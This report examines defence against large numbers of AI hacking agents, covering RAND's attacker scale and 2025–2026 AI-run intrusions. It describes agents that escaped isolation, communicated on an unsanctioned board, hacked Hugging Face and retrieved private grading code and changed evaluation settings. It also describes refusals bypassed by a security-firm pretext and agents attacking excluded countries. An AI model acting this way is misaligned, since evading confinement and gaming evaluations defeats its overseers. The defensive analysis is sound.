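# Defending against large numbers of superhuman AI agents

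## How security has been measured against human attackers

Computer security is the practice of protecting computers, networks and their data from theft, tampering and destruction. Attackers have nearly always been people, working alone or in teams, and defenders have judged a defence by how skilled and well funded a team it would stop. AI systems can now carry out much of an attack by themselves. Someone with enough computing power can run thousands of copies at once, and each may be better at the work than any human specialist. Defending against large numbers of superhuman AI agents means finding out which of today's defences would stop them and what to build where those defences would fail.

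### Threat models and flaws

A defender starts from a threat model, a description of who may attack, what they can do and what they want. A hospital may worry about criminals who lock its records and demand a ransom, while a weapons laboratory worries about spies who want to read its files without leaving a trace. When Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues were redesigning a system that preserves digital documents, they needed to describe the adversary before they could design the defences. They saw no consensus on a description, so they wrote their own in *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary*.

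A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its settings that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. NIST, the American standards institute, also counts weaknesses in an organisation's procedures, such as a help desk that resets passwords for anyone who phones. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability, but only on systems where it is installed. For example, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes how criminals using the SamSam ransomware broke into systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws that had been on public lists since 2012 or earlier.

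A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no patch exists when someone first uses it. Serious flaws are common enough that zero-days are not especially rare. RAND counts almost 30,000 reported vulnerabilities over a decade that scored at least 9 out of 10 for severity. OpenSSL, a program that encrypts a large share of internet traffic, had 21 high-severity vulnerabilities in nine years. Some attackers find such flaws years before anyone reports them, and RAND advises expecting a capable attacker to hold several unreported ones at any time.

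### An ordinary break-in

Attackers can break in without a zero-day. On 25 August 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published an account of two test attacks by its red team, specialists who break into an organisation with its consent. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the team found a web application at a government services organisation that still had its default password. The team also sent phishing emails, which trick the reader into opening something malicious, from an internal address, and took over four employees' computers. Each computer was a foothold, which is an attacker's first access to one machine or account inside a network.

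An attacker who gets into an office computer can open only what its owner's account can open, so they look for accounts with more access. Most company networks have a central directory that sets what each account may do on each machine. A domain administrator account has full rights over that directory and therefore controls every machine. CISA's team gained this control through bad settings. A default setting let ordinary users register new machines on the network. The organisation had also misconfigured the digital certificates that accounts use to prove their identity, and such a mistake can let one account pass for a more powerful one. The team found database passwords in plain text as well, and long-lived keys to the organisation's Amazon cloud account. Security software raised alerts, but staff did not act on them effectively. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure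 Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the organisation learned of the intrusion only when CISA told it.

The same team attacked a water utility at the same time with nearly identical methods, but the utility's defenders did much better, according to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). Three employees clicked on malicious links, and each click set off an alert. Staff cut the three computers off the network after about ten, two and twenty minutes, which ended the attack. They had acted within the breakout time, the interval between an attacker gaining a foothold and reaching a second machine or gaining higher privileges.

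To continue the test, the utility's staff then ran the team's program on a machine chosen for the purpose. eWeek reports that from there the team found a readable password for a service account, an account used by a program rather than a person. The account had far more rights than it needed, enough to retrieve the directory's stored password data, and the team took control of the utility's whole domain too. CISA identified no zero-day at either organisation.

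*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the defence company Lockheed Martin, gives the usual description of an intrusion by well-funded, trained attackers who run campaigns of several years against chosen targets. It divides the intrusion into seven stages, together called a kill chain. The attacker studies and selects a target, prepares a malicious payload, delivers it, triggers it by exploiting a flaw, installs software that maintains access, opens a channel for sending commands, and finally acts on the objective. If the attacker fails at any one stage, that interrupts the whole chain.

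### Layers, and security against whom

Defenders use several layers of defence because an attacker who must get past all of them to reach the target is stopped by a single failure. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using these layers. In a blockade, the defender sets up enough barriers that no attacker gets through them all, even if each barrier is weak. In a delay strategy, the barriers only have to slow the attacker until the defender notices and throws the attacker out.

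The water utility's response worked by delaying the attackers. In an earlier exercise, described in CISA (2024), the defense was closer to a blockade. CISA's team entered through a known vulnerability in an unpatched web server and took over that whole part of the network, but at first could not move beyond it.

The number of layers of defence a system needs depends on who is attacking it, and no number makes it secure against every attacker. RAND lists American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. Anyone who claims that a system is secure therefore has to specify the attacker, which requires some way of ranking attackers.

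### RAND's five kinds of attacker

The ranking that AI companies and their critics use most comes from the same 2024 report. The report focuses on the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without restriction. It sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each category has a corresponding security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop an OC3 operation.

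| Category | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, disgruntled employees | SL3, with two independent layers |
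| OC4 | 100, with state support | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4, with four independent layers |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | SL5, with eight independent layers |

The requirements rise steeply from SL1 to SL5. SL1 covers what most competent companies already do, such as asking for a second proof of identity at login and updating software fairly often. SL3 adds protection against the organisation's own employees. SL5 requires keeping the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where customers are using the model. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

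These levels rest on expert judgement. The research team interviewed 32 specialists, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and asked how feasible each would be for each category of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. The team then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it stops. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, so those levels are a fair summary of professional practice. They disagreed profoundly about the top of the scale, so the upper levels average opinions that were far apart. Some specialists thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

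Each score is the likelihood that a single operation succeeds, which matters a great deal when there are many attackers. RAND notes that the chance of at least one success is higher if many attempts are likely, but the categories don't include the number of attempts.

### Later versions of the scale

Researchers have since extended the levels several times, mostly to cover other things worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which can leak through conversations and documents as well as through computers. It identifies 44 ways to steal such insights and reprints the 2024 attacker categories unchanged. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* likewise splits the levels into one set for weights and one for algorithmic secrets, and it forecasts AI's hacking ability separately.

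In other work, the attacker is still human but uses AI as a tool. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of cyber risk whose attackers come from RAND's categories, beginning with an OC1 amateur who tricks people by email. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes describing attackers by six attributes instead of a single rank. It is meant for developers of open-weight models, who cannot cut off a user because anyone can download the model's files and run them.

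*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to extending this approach to AI attackers. It is a draft standard for the top level, written by a task force that draws on AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. Its main adversary is still comparable to 1,000 people with up to $1 billion. It also classes AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the building as a distinct form of insider threat. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues expect defences against states to cover much of that danger and leave measures specific to AI to later versions. People who rate an AI system as an attacker tend to ask which human team it could replace, which is a reasonable way to rate one system but not a way to predict what ten thousand would do.

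### What the human standard assumes

Scales of this kind depend on some assumptions about people, the most basic being that experts are scarce. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Most organisations could expect never to face an attacker of that quality.

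Expert time is scarce, so attackers also have to choose their targets. A specialist can't spend the same month inside two networks, and the most capable states tailor their work to each target. A small firm with poor security has had some protection because it wasn't worth a month of an expert's time.

The five categories are also based on human speed, so they measure effort in days, weeks, months and years. The water utility's staff took twenty minutes, which was quick enough because the intruders had not yet moved on.

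Human teams also lose some of what they learn about a network when members change jobs or turn to another target, because part of that knowledge is in their memories rather than in notes. A defender who has driven out one intruder can therefore hope that the next will have to learn almost everything about the network again. This is an inference from how human teams work, not a measured result, and RAND's definitions do not mention it.

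RAND's scoring does account for fear of being caught, because it asked experts to consider whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks, as well as whether the attack was possible. Lohn observes that attackers often move slowly, even when they could move fast, to avoid setting off alerts. The security writer Bruce Schneier also points to moral restraint in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026). He thinks murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because their long training also teaches them a code of conduct, and that people who get the ability without the training may lack the code. He argues from experience and has no figures for hackers.

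### What an AI agent changes

Defenders have faced large numbers of attacks before, from unskilled people running hacking tools that others wrote and from computer worms that copy themselves from machine to machine. But these attacks repeat the same method. Lohn points out that they typically all fail or all succeed against a given target, since a defence that stops one copy will stop the next. Independent attempts are more dangerous because they differ enough that the failure of one doesn't help predict whether the next will fail. Until recently, only people could make independent attempts.

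An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. *Cybersecurity AI: The Dangerous Gap Between Automation and Autonomy* (2025) contrasts agents with older security tools, which run searches that a programmer defined in advance. An agent reasons about its approach and changes strategy as it works. If one password fails, it can look for a configuration file or write a new exploit.

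A superhuman agent is one that beats the best human specialists at a given task, here breaking into computer systems, even if it is no better than people at anything else. One narrow comparison comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which teams break into prepared systems to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Cybersecurity AI: The World's Top AI Agent for Security Capture-the-Flag* (2025) reports that AI agents now systematically outperform elite human teams at these contests. The paper's own agent reached first place in a contest on industrial systems, working 37% faster. But a contest puzzle is much simpler than a company network with staff watching it, so winning a contest does not show who is better at breaking into a real network.

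By late 2026 the strongest models can find flaws, write exploits and carry an intrusion through several stages with little human direction. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) states that existing models can mount sophisticated cyber attacks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people were given eight hours and chatbots from August 2025 to solve a set of hacking challenges, almost nobody solved the harder ones. In April 2026 the researchers gave the same challenges to publicly available Claude models, with simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge. The models solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and one model continued an intrusion that a different model had started. Newer models have since gone further. The researchers concluded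 that tests on undefended systems, including many cyber ranges (simulated networks on which people practise attack and defence), were becoming too easy to be informative, and that future tests need defenders who fight back.

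## What attacks run by many AI agents have done so far

Between November 2025 and November 2026, companies and governments described several real intrusions in which AI agents did much of the work. The targets had login limits, security software and sometimes staff keeping watch, so these intrusions provide some of the evidence that tests on undefended systems lack. The accounts vary a lot in quality. A few give times to the second while others give only a total, and most come from companies that sell security products or AI models.

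### The espionage campaign of 2025

The first case to get wide attention was an espionage campaign detected in mid-September 2025 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them.

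The operators got round Claude's refusals by telling it that it worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Copies of Claude then mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried out stolen passwords and sorted through the data they found. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from studying a target to attacking it. The operators also had to check the model's results, because it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret.

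Security researchers soon questioned this account. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could check against their own records. It also had to correct the attack's reported speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. In *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, Goodin (2025) reports that some specialists doubted attackers could get such reliable work from models that everyone else found erratic. Others compared the models to older hacking toolkits, which had helped attackers without making them much more dangerous.

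The 80 to 90% figure also depends on what counts as work. If a model sends thousands of requests and a person makes five decisions, the model has taken nearly all the actions, but the person chose the targets and decided when to attack. Later cases can't confirm what happened in this one, but they make Anthropic's main claim more plausible, because outside observers recovered logs of agents doing the same kinds of task.

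### A campaign run on DeepSeek

One such set of logs belonged to a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai, who sent orders by chat message to an agent running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the logs because the agent made a mistake when the hacker had it start a file server. It shared the hacker's entire home folder instead of a separate one, which put target lists, access keys and records of the agent's sessions on the open internet.

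In one attack session from 7 May 2026, Unit 42 found no human input after the first instruction. The agent began with a published flaw in a program for building AI applications. It found 84 installations on the internet and scanned them. One ran a vulnerable version, but the exploit needed settings that the owner had not turned on. The agent concluded that the product wasn't worth more effort and looked for a better target. It compared how widely ten product families were installed, searched for popular public exploits, and chose a program for automating office tasks, which had about 647,000 installations worldwide.

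Of these, 25,209 were in China. The agent sampled about 100, contacted roughly 40 and found three that ran vulnerable versions. This exploit needed a web form that anyone could fill in without logging in, but the only forms the agent found required a login. A scan of more than 50 other targets turned up no open form either. The record ends there and shows no break-ins.

The same hacker had more success working manually with conventional scripts. Unit 42 confirmed that the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems this way. The hacker attacked one government body in Malaysia for several days, refining the method along the way. Across the manual and AI-run operations, the hacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets. The true total is unknown because the hacker had deleted a file that listed others.

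Unit 42 estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. It also argues that the agent failed only narrowly, since it would have compromised targets with weaker settings. That is probably right, but ordinary settings stopped the agent at every target it tried. The agent relied on exploits that other people had published, so the case provides little evidence about agents that can write their own.

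### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation scored them. OpenAI's own account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), adds that on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. Of the cases described here, this one gives the clearest evidence of agents using one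 another's results to get deeper into a system.

### The PaperCut campaign

The most detailed account of a criminal campaign comes from GreyNoise, a company that runs internet sensors designed to attract attackers. GreyNoise had been following one network address since early July 2026, when someone was using it to attack firewalls and similar equipment. On 31 August the user of that address, probably a Russian speaker, began targeting PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing. By default PaperCut runs with the highest privileges on its Windows server, and the server usually belongs to the organisation's central directory. Access to that server is therefore more useful to an attacker than access to an ordinary office computer.

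PaperCut's maker had published emergency patches on 27 August for two flaws that together let an outsider skip the login and run commands on the server. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws by then, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. The patches gave others a clue to the flaws, because comparing a program before and after a patch shows what changed.

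The attacker opened an empty workspace at 14:44 UTC on 31 August and had AI agents make that comparison. By 16:09 they had built a scanning tool, and 18 seconds later it had identified 462 servers that might be vulnerable. By 16:26 the list of possible targets had grown to 1,005 addresses. The agents then practised on a test network with a vulnerable server, a directory and eight invented users. At 18:39, just under four hours after the start, they ran commands on a victim's server in Australia. By 21:00 they had domain administrator control there.

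The main campaign started at 08:30 the next morning. It used hundreds of agents running on a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. They broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, began collecting passwords within a minute, and had reached 78 organisations after an hour. In the afternoon they found and fixed a bug in their attack without stopping. By the end of the day they had entered more than 223 servers. When the last break-in ended on the afternoon of 2 September, they had entered at least 440 servers in 48 countries. GreyNoise could link these to 395 named organisations. Nearly half of the servers were in education, probably because many of PaperCut's customers are.

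GreyNoise told SC Media that the agents carried out the overwhelming majority of tasks autonomously, with a handful of apparent human interruptions. Blackpoint, another security company, separately observed the same campaign and recovered files that the attacker had left exposed. It found software that saved what the agents learned from one run to the next, so what they learned while studying the flaws was still available when they attacked.

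The agents got much less far inside most of these networks. GreyNoise's totals show the drop at each stage:

| What the agents achieved | Number of victims | Share of 440 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on the server | 440 | 100% |
| Collected login details | 280 | 64% |
| Extracted secrets of the operating system or the domain | 147 | 33% |
| Gained domain administrator control | 12 | 3% |

Where the agents tried to gain full control of a network, their success rate could be far higher than the 3% implied by the last row. Nobody has published the number of networks in which they tried. GreyNoise says that the attacker did not immediately follow up on every break-in, and some victims saw no further activity for days. The count of domain takeovers may also be slightly off, because GreyNoise's breakdown by country shows none in Australia, although its timeline places the first one there.

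The agents' successful domain takeovers took between five and 144 minutes. They needed seven minutes at an American high school. The fastest takeover was quicker than two of the three responses by the water utility's staff in CISA's test, though an attacker starting from an office computer with few privileges would probably have needed longer.

Every takeover exploited one of three existing weaknesses. Some servers held login details for a more powerful account. Some networks lacked patches for flaws made public in 2021. In other cases, PaperCut ran on the machine that controlled the directory, or under an account that was already a domain administrator, so the agents only had to create a new administrator account for themselves. The attacks failed against better-protected targets. In at least one case, a filter run by the internet company Cloudflare blocked the attack before it reached the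 server.

The agents also attacked victims in countries they had been told to avoid. The attacker had listed 28 such countries, starting with Russia and China, but GreyNoise's figures include 20 victims in eight of them, with nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. GreyNoise does not know why. The attacker had sorted addresses by country with a free location database, so errors in the database might explain some of the cases.

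GreyNoise also found no evidence of whether the attacker planned to steal data, demand ransoms or pass the access on to someone else. Earlier break-ins through PaperCut have led to extortion, so the eventual harm may be greater than anything in the count.

### The ARTEX intrusions

By the autumn, attackers no longer had to build such a system themselves. In July 2026, a Chinese developer released ARTEX, a tool for authorised security tests. It takes a goal in plain language and directs a team of agents from the first search to the theft of data. It works with almost any AI model. The developer withdrew it in October, but copies remain available. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) finds that criminals were using it by August and that attackers mostly run it on cheap DeepSeek models. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX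 control panels exposed on the internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and many more panels are probably hidden.

Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes the campaign with the most published figures. Microsoft attributes it to Storm-0940, its name for a group aligned with the Chinese state, which targeted hundreds of organisations from September. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group spent four days in October guessing passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. The effort failed, with more than 151,000 unsuccessful attempts made at up to 2,900 a minute. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) adds that nearly 98% of this activity ran into account lockouts,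 a common rule that blocks an account after too many wrong passwords.

The next day the group attacked ConnectWise, a company whose backup service had customers' permission to enter their Microsoft accounts. With credentials stolen from the service, the agents could use that permission to log in to customers' systems. In some of these systems, they studied the directory, added their own login credentials and changed which accounts had special privileges. ConnectWise shut the service down over a weekend and began restoring it several days later.

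Nobody has said publicly how many customers the agents compromised. Microsoft wrote that the group could "reach" more than 2,250 tenants (a tenant is one organisation's separate space in a cloud service). The FBI later wrote in an alert that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250, which sounds stronger but is probably the same figure. Microsoft also said that most of the group's attempts failed, but that the group gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations". In several cases, the group gained this access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation.

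Other groups have used ARTEX too. The FBI links it to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed personal information about roughly 67,000 people, and Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) covers further attacks on that sector. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used it. Greig's *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (2026) reports that they include state-backed hackers from China and North Korea. It also cites press reports that attackers had used ARTEX against the CIA and two other American intelligence bodies, but gives no details of how far they got.

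According to the FBI's list of observed behaviour, the agents catalogued more than 110,000 entries in company directories and looked for machines that lacked a particular security product. They also tried several ways to reach the machines that control a domain, and security software blocked at least some of those attempts. The list also includes the theft of the key that a domain uses to confirm the identity of its accounts, so agents gained very deep control in at least one case. The FBI doesn't say how many attempts were blocked or how many keys were stolen.

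Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar view in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as seeing this rise since September, with ARTEX the main tool. None of the weaknesses was new, and the agents' tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would lack. The NCSC attributed the agents' advantage to speed, low cost, exhaustive searching and immediate learning from failure. Some attacks caused downtime, while others left a foothold for people or agents to use later, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

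Victims can end up paying to run the attackers' AI agents. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes an Amazon investigation into groups that used ARTEX to steal access keys for AI models. The groups then used the stolen keys to pay for the agents that searched for more keys.

### What grew with the number of agents

The search for weak systems grew the most. Human attackers tend to skip neglected systems, such as an old supplier portal or a forgotten test server, but the FBI finds that ARTEX is especially good at exploiting them. In 2026, the scarcity of expert attackers already gave small or obscure targets little protection. Many of the schools in the PaperCut campaign would have made poor targets for a skilled human team working on one network at a time.

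Attackers also gained first entry to more targets, but only where many targets shared a weakness. The PaperCut agents used the same pair of flaws on every server, as a computer worm would, so a patched server was safe from all of them. ConnectWise's customers shared a supplier, and one set of stolen credentials gave attackers a way into many of them. When Storm-0940 had no common flaw or supplier to exploit, its 151,000 guesses all failed because each met the same lockout rule, which made the attempts far from independent. The agents shortened the time available to repair a shared flaw, since they could go from a published patch to a working attack in an afternoon.

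Deep takeovers of networks increased less, possibly because the agents were worse at this stage. It requires more adaptation, since every network has its own accounts and mistakes. The blocked movements in the FBI's alert and the DeepSeek agent's failures fit that explanation. Another possible reason is that the attackers had more victims than they could use, which would explain the idle days in the PaperCut campaign. If that is the main reason, deep takeovers could increase quickly once attackers let agents continue without waiting for a person.

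The agents also did not reliably do what their operators wanted. One exposed its operator's files, others attacked countries on their exclusion list, and OpenAI's agents talked to each other when they should have been isolated. An odd decision may be rare for one agent, but an operator running hundreds should expect some every day. Such mistakes have helped defenders so far, and so has the agents' conspicuous activity. Microsoft says that ARTEX does not try to hide its activity by default, but the NCSC warns that later tools may be stealthier.

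### What case reports leave out

These cases include only attacks that someone noticed, often because the attacker was careless. Unit 42 and Blackpoint found exposed folders, and GreyNoise was already watching the address that the PaperCut attacker used. More careful attackers would be missing from this record. Anthropic has studied a larger group of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out more for how well they orchestrate AI than for their technical skill. But this sample, too, is limited to users of Anthropic's models whom its filters and investigators caught.

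Failed attacks are missing as well. An organisation that blocks an intruder has little reason to publicise it and may not know the intruder was an AI agent. Without the failures, nobody can calculate how often attempts succeed. Dividing the 440 PaperCut servers by the 1,005 addresses on the early list gives 44%, but this isn't a reliable success rate because the attacker kept changing the list and many of the addresses may never have been vulnerable. The NCSC gives no number for its "marked rise", and part of the rise could reflect how easy noisy agents are to spot.

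The reports also don't compare the agents with people. Criminals used automated scripts to exploit newly published flaws long before AI agents existed, and a skilled person with a good script might have entered many of the same PaperCut servers. The agents probably made a difference by preparing the attack within hours and then working on many networks at once. To measure that difference, researchers would have to give people and agents the same targets and the same amount of time.

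Most of the agents in the criminal cases ran on cheap models and exploited publicly known flaws. No published evidence shows them beating the best human specialists at breaking into a defended network. These attacks are therefore a poor guide to the limits of superhuman agents, and the defences that stopped them in 2026 have not been tested against agents that can find large numbers of new flaws.

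## Describing an attacker made of many agents

A large group of AI agents is hard to place on RAND's scale of attackers. The agents in the PaperCut campaign entered hundreds of networks but gained full control of very few. A rank low enough to reflect the limited danger to any one well-maintained network would understate the hundreds of break-ins. A defender can describe such an attacker better with five quantities: how many independent attempts it can make, how fast it works, how skilled it is, what each attempt costs, and how much its agents share what they learn. These quantities can change independently, and each makes a different defence harder to maintain.

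### Independent attempts

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of getting past a defence, and the attacker tries 100 times. If the attempts are copies of one method, they all succeed or all fail, so the attacker's overall chance is still 1%. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Most real attacks fall between these two cases.

A human expert can prepare only a few distinct attacks on a target before running out of money or patience. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that attackers can keep trying until one campaign succeeds, and that a failure does them little harm unless it reveals their methods or equipment. If agents can make more attempts, defenders have to stop a larger share of them to keep the number of intrusions constant. This is a problem for barriers that usually work but sometimes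 fail, such as filters for malicious email.

Whether two attempts are independent also depends on the defence they meet. For *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) gave agents a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. The agents had to write exploits that worked despite various protective measures, and they produced more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios. A measure that stopped one exploit might not have stopped another, so the attempts were at least partly independent against these measures. But a single patch for the flaw would have stopped them all. A defender therefore has to count independent attempts separately for each defence.

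Where the attempts take place also matters. An agent that searches for flaws in its own copy of a program can fail a thousand times without anyone noticing. Heelan contrasts this with work inside a victim's network, where one wrong move can alert the staff and end the operation. Monitoring gives a defender some protection against attempts on the live network, but none against the earlier search for flaws.

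The clearest experiment on varied attempts comes from Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm that uses an open-weight language model to work out a separate attack for each machine it meets. They released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 machines, each with at least one planted weakness. Only 44% of its attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. After seven days, though, it had administrator control of 23 machines on average, or 70% of the network, because other copies retried the machines that had resisted. (The paper gives 73.8%, but that figure comes from dividing the machines taken over by the 31.3 weaknesses that the worm identified on average, not by all 33 machines.)

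The worm's attempts were not fully independent, since failures were concentrated on the more difficult machines. The network had no antivirus software, active firewall or staff on watch, so the worm could retry without consequence. On a defended network, each failure would have given staff a chance to notice the worm.

### Speed

Once inside a network, an agent can do much of a human expert's work in a fraction of the time. This strains every defence that waits for a person to act, such as an analyst who reads alerts or a manager who has to approve disconnecting a server.

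Some steps of an attack don't get faster with AI. Lohn notes that attackers still have to wait for someone to open a phishing email, that the network limits how fast stolen files can move, and that a disk takes just as long to encrypt whoever gives the command. Language models are also slow compared with other software. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Marcus Hutchins puts leading models at 30 to 400 tokens (pieces of words) per second. *AI Can Hack Everything?* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the worm Guan and colleagues built took roughly five days to reach half of its small network. A single figure for an attacker's speed is therefore misleading, and a defender does better to estimate the time needed for each stage.

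A thousand agents may not get through one network much faster than ten, because many steps have to happen in order. But they could enter a thousand networks in the same hour. That would be a serious problem for a security company that watches hundreds of clients with one team.

### Skill

RAND's scale already measures skill, which defenders still need to know. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes two ways that AI can help attackers. "Capability uplift" lets people carry out attacks they couldn't before, while "throughput uplift" lets them carry out more attacks, faster. The paper concluded that AI mainly added speed and scale at the time.

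That conclusion is now out of date. Ivezic describes how Mythos, an Anthropic model, found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system with no human help after the first instruction. It also chained four flaws to attack a web browser. Specialists already knew the techniques, but the flaws and some of the combinations were new.

Greater skill puts the most strain on patching, because an agent that finds its own zero-days may get into a fully updated system.

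Skill also varies by stage. The worm in the experiment identified the right weakness in 82% of its attempts and copied itself onto 88% of the machines it had taken over. Exploitation was its weakest stage, at 44%. In about two-thirds of the failures at that stage, the agent chose a suitable technique but wrote bad code. The worm ran on a 2025 model small enough for a single chip, and a model that writes better code would probably avoid many of these failures. Estimates of skill go out of date quickly, so a defender should record when each one was made.

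### Cost per attempt

An expert's time costs the same whether or not an attack works, so attempting attacks that will probably fail is expensive. Agents make these attempts much cheaper. Heelan's runs cost about $30 each. The most difficult exploit took just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the parallel runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) finds that agents solve steadily more capture-the-flag challenges as their budgets rise, so attackers can also pay for a better chance of success. Taking over a whole network costs more. Marcus Hutchins calculates that a criminal could have hired several people for the cost of each successful takeover of a test network by an early version of Mythos.

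Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger from AI is that it sharply lowers the cost of attack stages that used to take months of expert work. They propose tracking the price of a fixed "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track inflation. Many organisations have unknowingly relied on being unprofitable to attack, and lower costs weaken that protection.

### Shared learning

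When one copy of the test worm found a password, it put the password in a shared store, and copies elsewhere could use it moments later. Copies also reserved targets so that no two attacked the same machine, and each new copy received a list of the remaining targets. A human team can also share notes, but its members have to write and read them.

When agents share what they learn, they weaken any defence that relies on a secret or on an intruder having to start from scratch. If several machines have the same password, agents that break into one may then be able to break into all the others at once. Sharing also makes recovery harder, because cleaning the infected machine is not enough if agents elsewhere still have the passwords and network map taken from it.

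Lohn expects separate attackers to be reluctant to share widely, because defenders might listen in, learn which defences no longer work and repair them. That risk is a good reason for rival gangs to keep secrets, but it gives a single operator little reason to stop its own agents from sharing. A defender should therefore estimate sharing within a group of agents separately from sharing between groups. Sharing may also make attempts less independent, since agents that read the same mistaken note may all fail in the same way.

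### Whether the threat is new

Security specialists disagree about whether all this is a new kind of threat. Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron think it is. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), they write that AI agents rival and sometimes surpass elite human hackers, and that AI can turn rare expertise into a commodity. Agents are useful to an attacker if they excel in just one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. The three also warn that defenders can no longer count on having time to patch a flaw after it becomes public.

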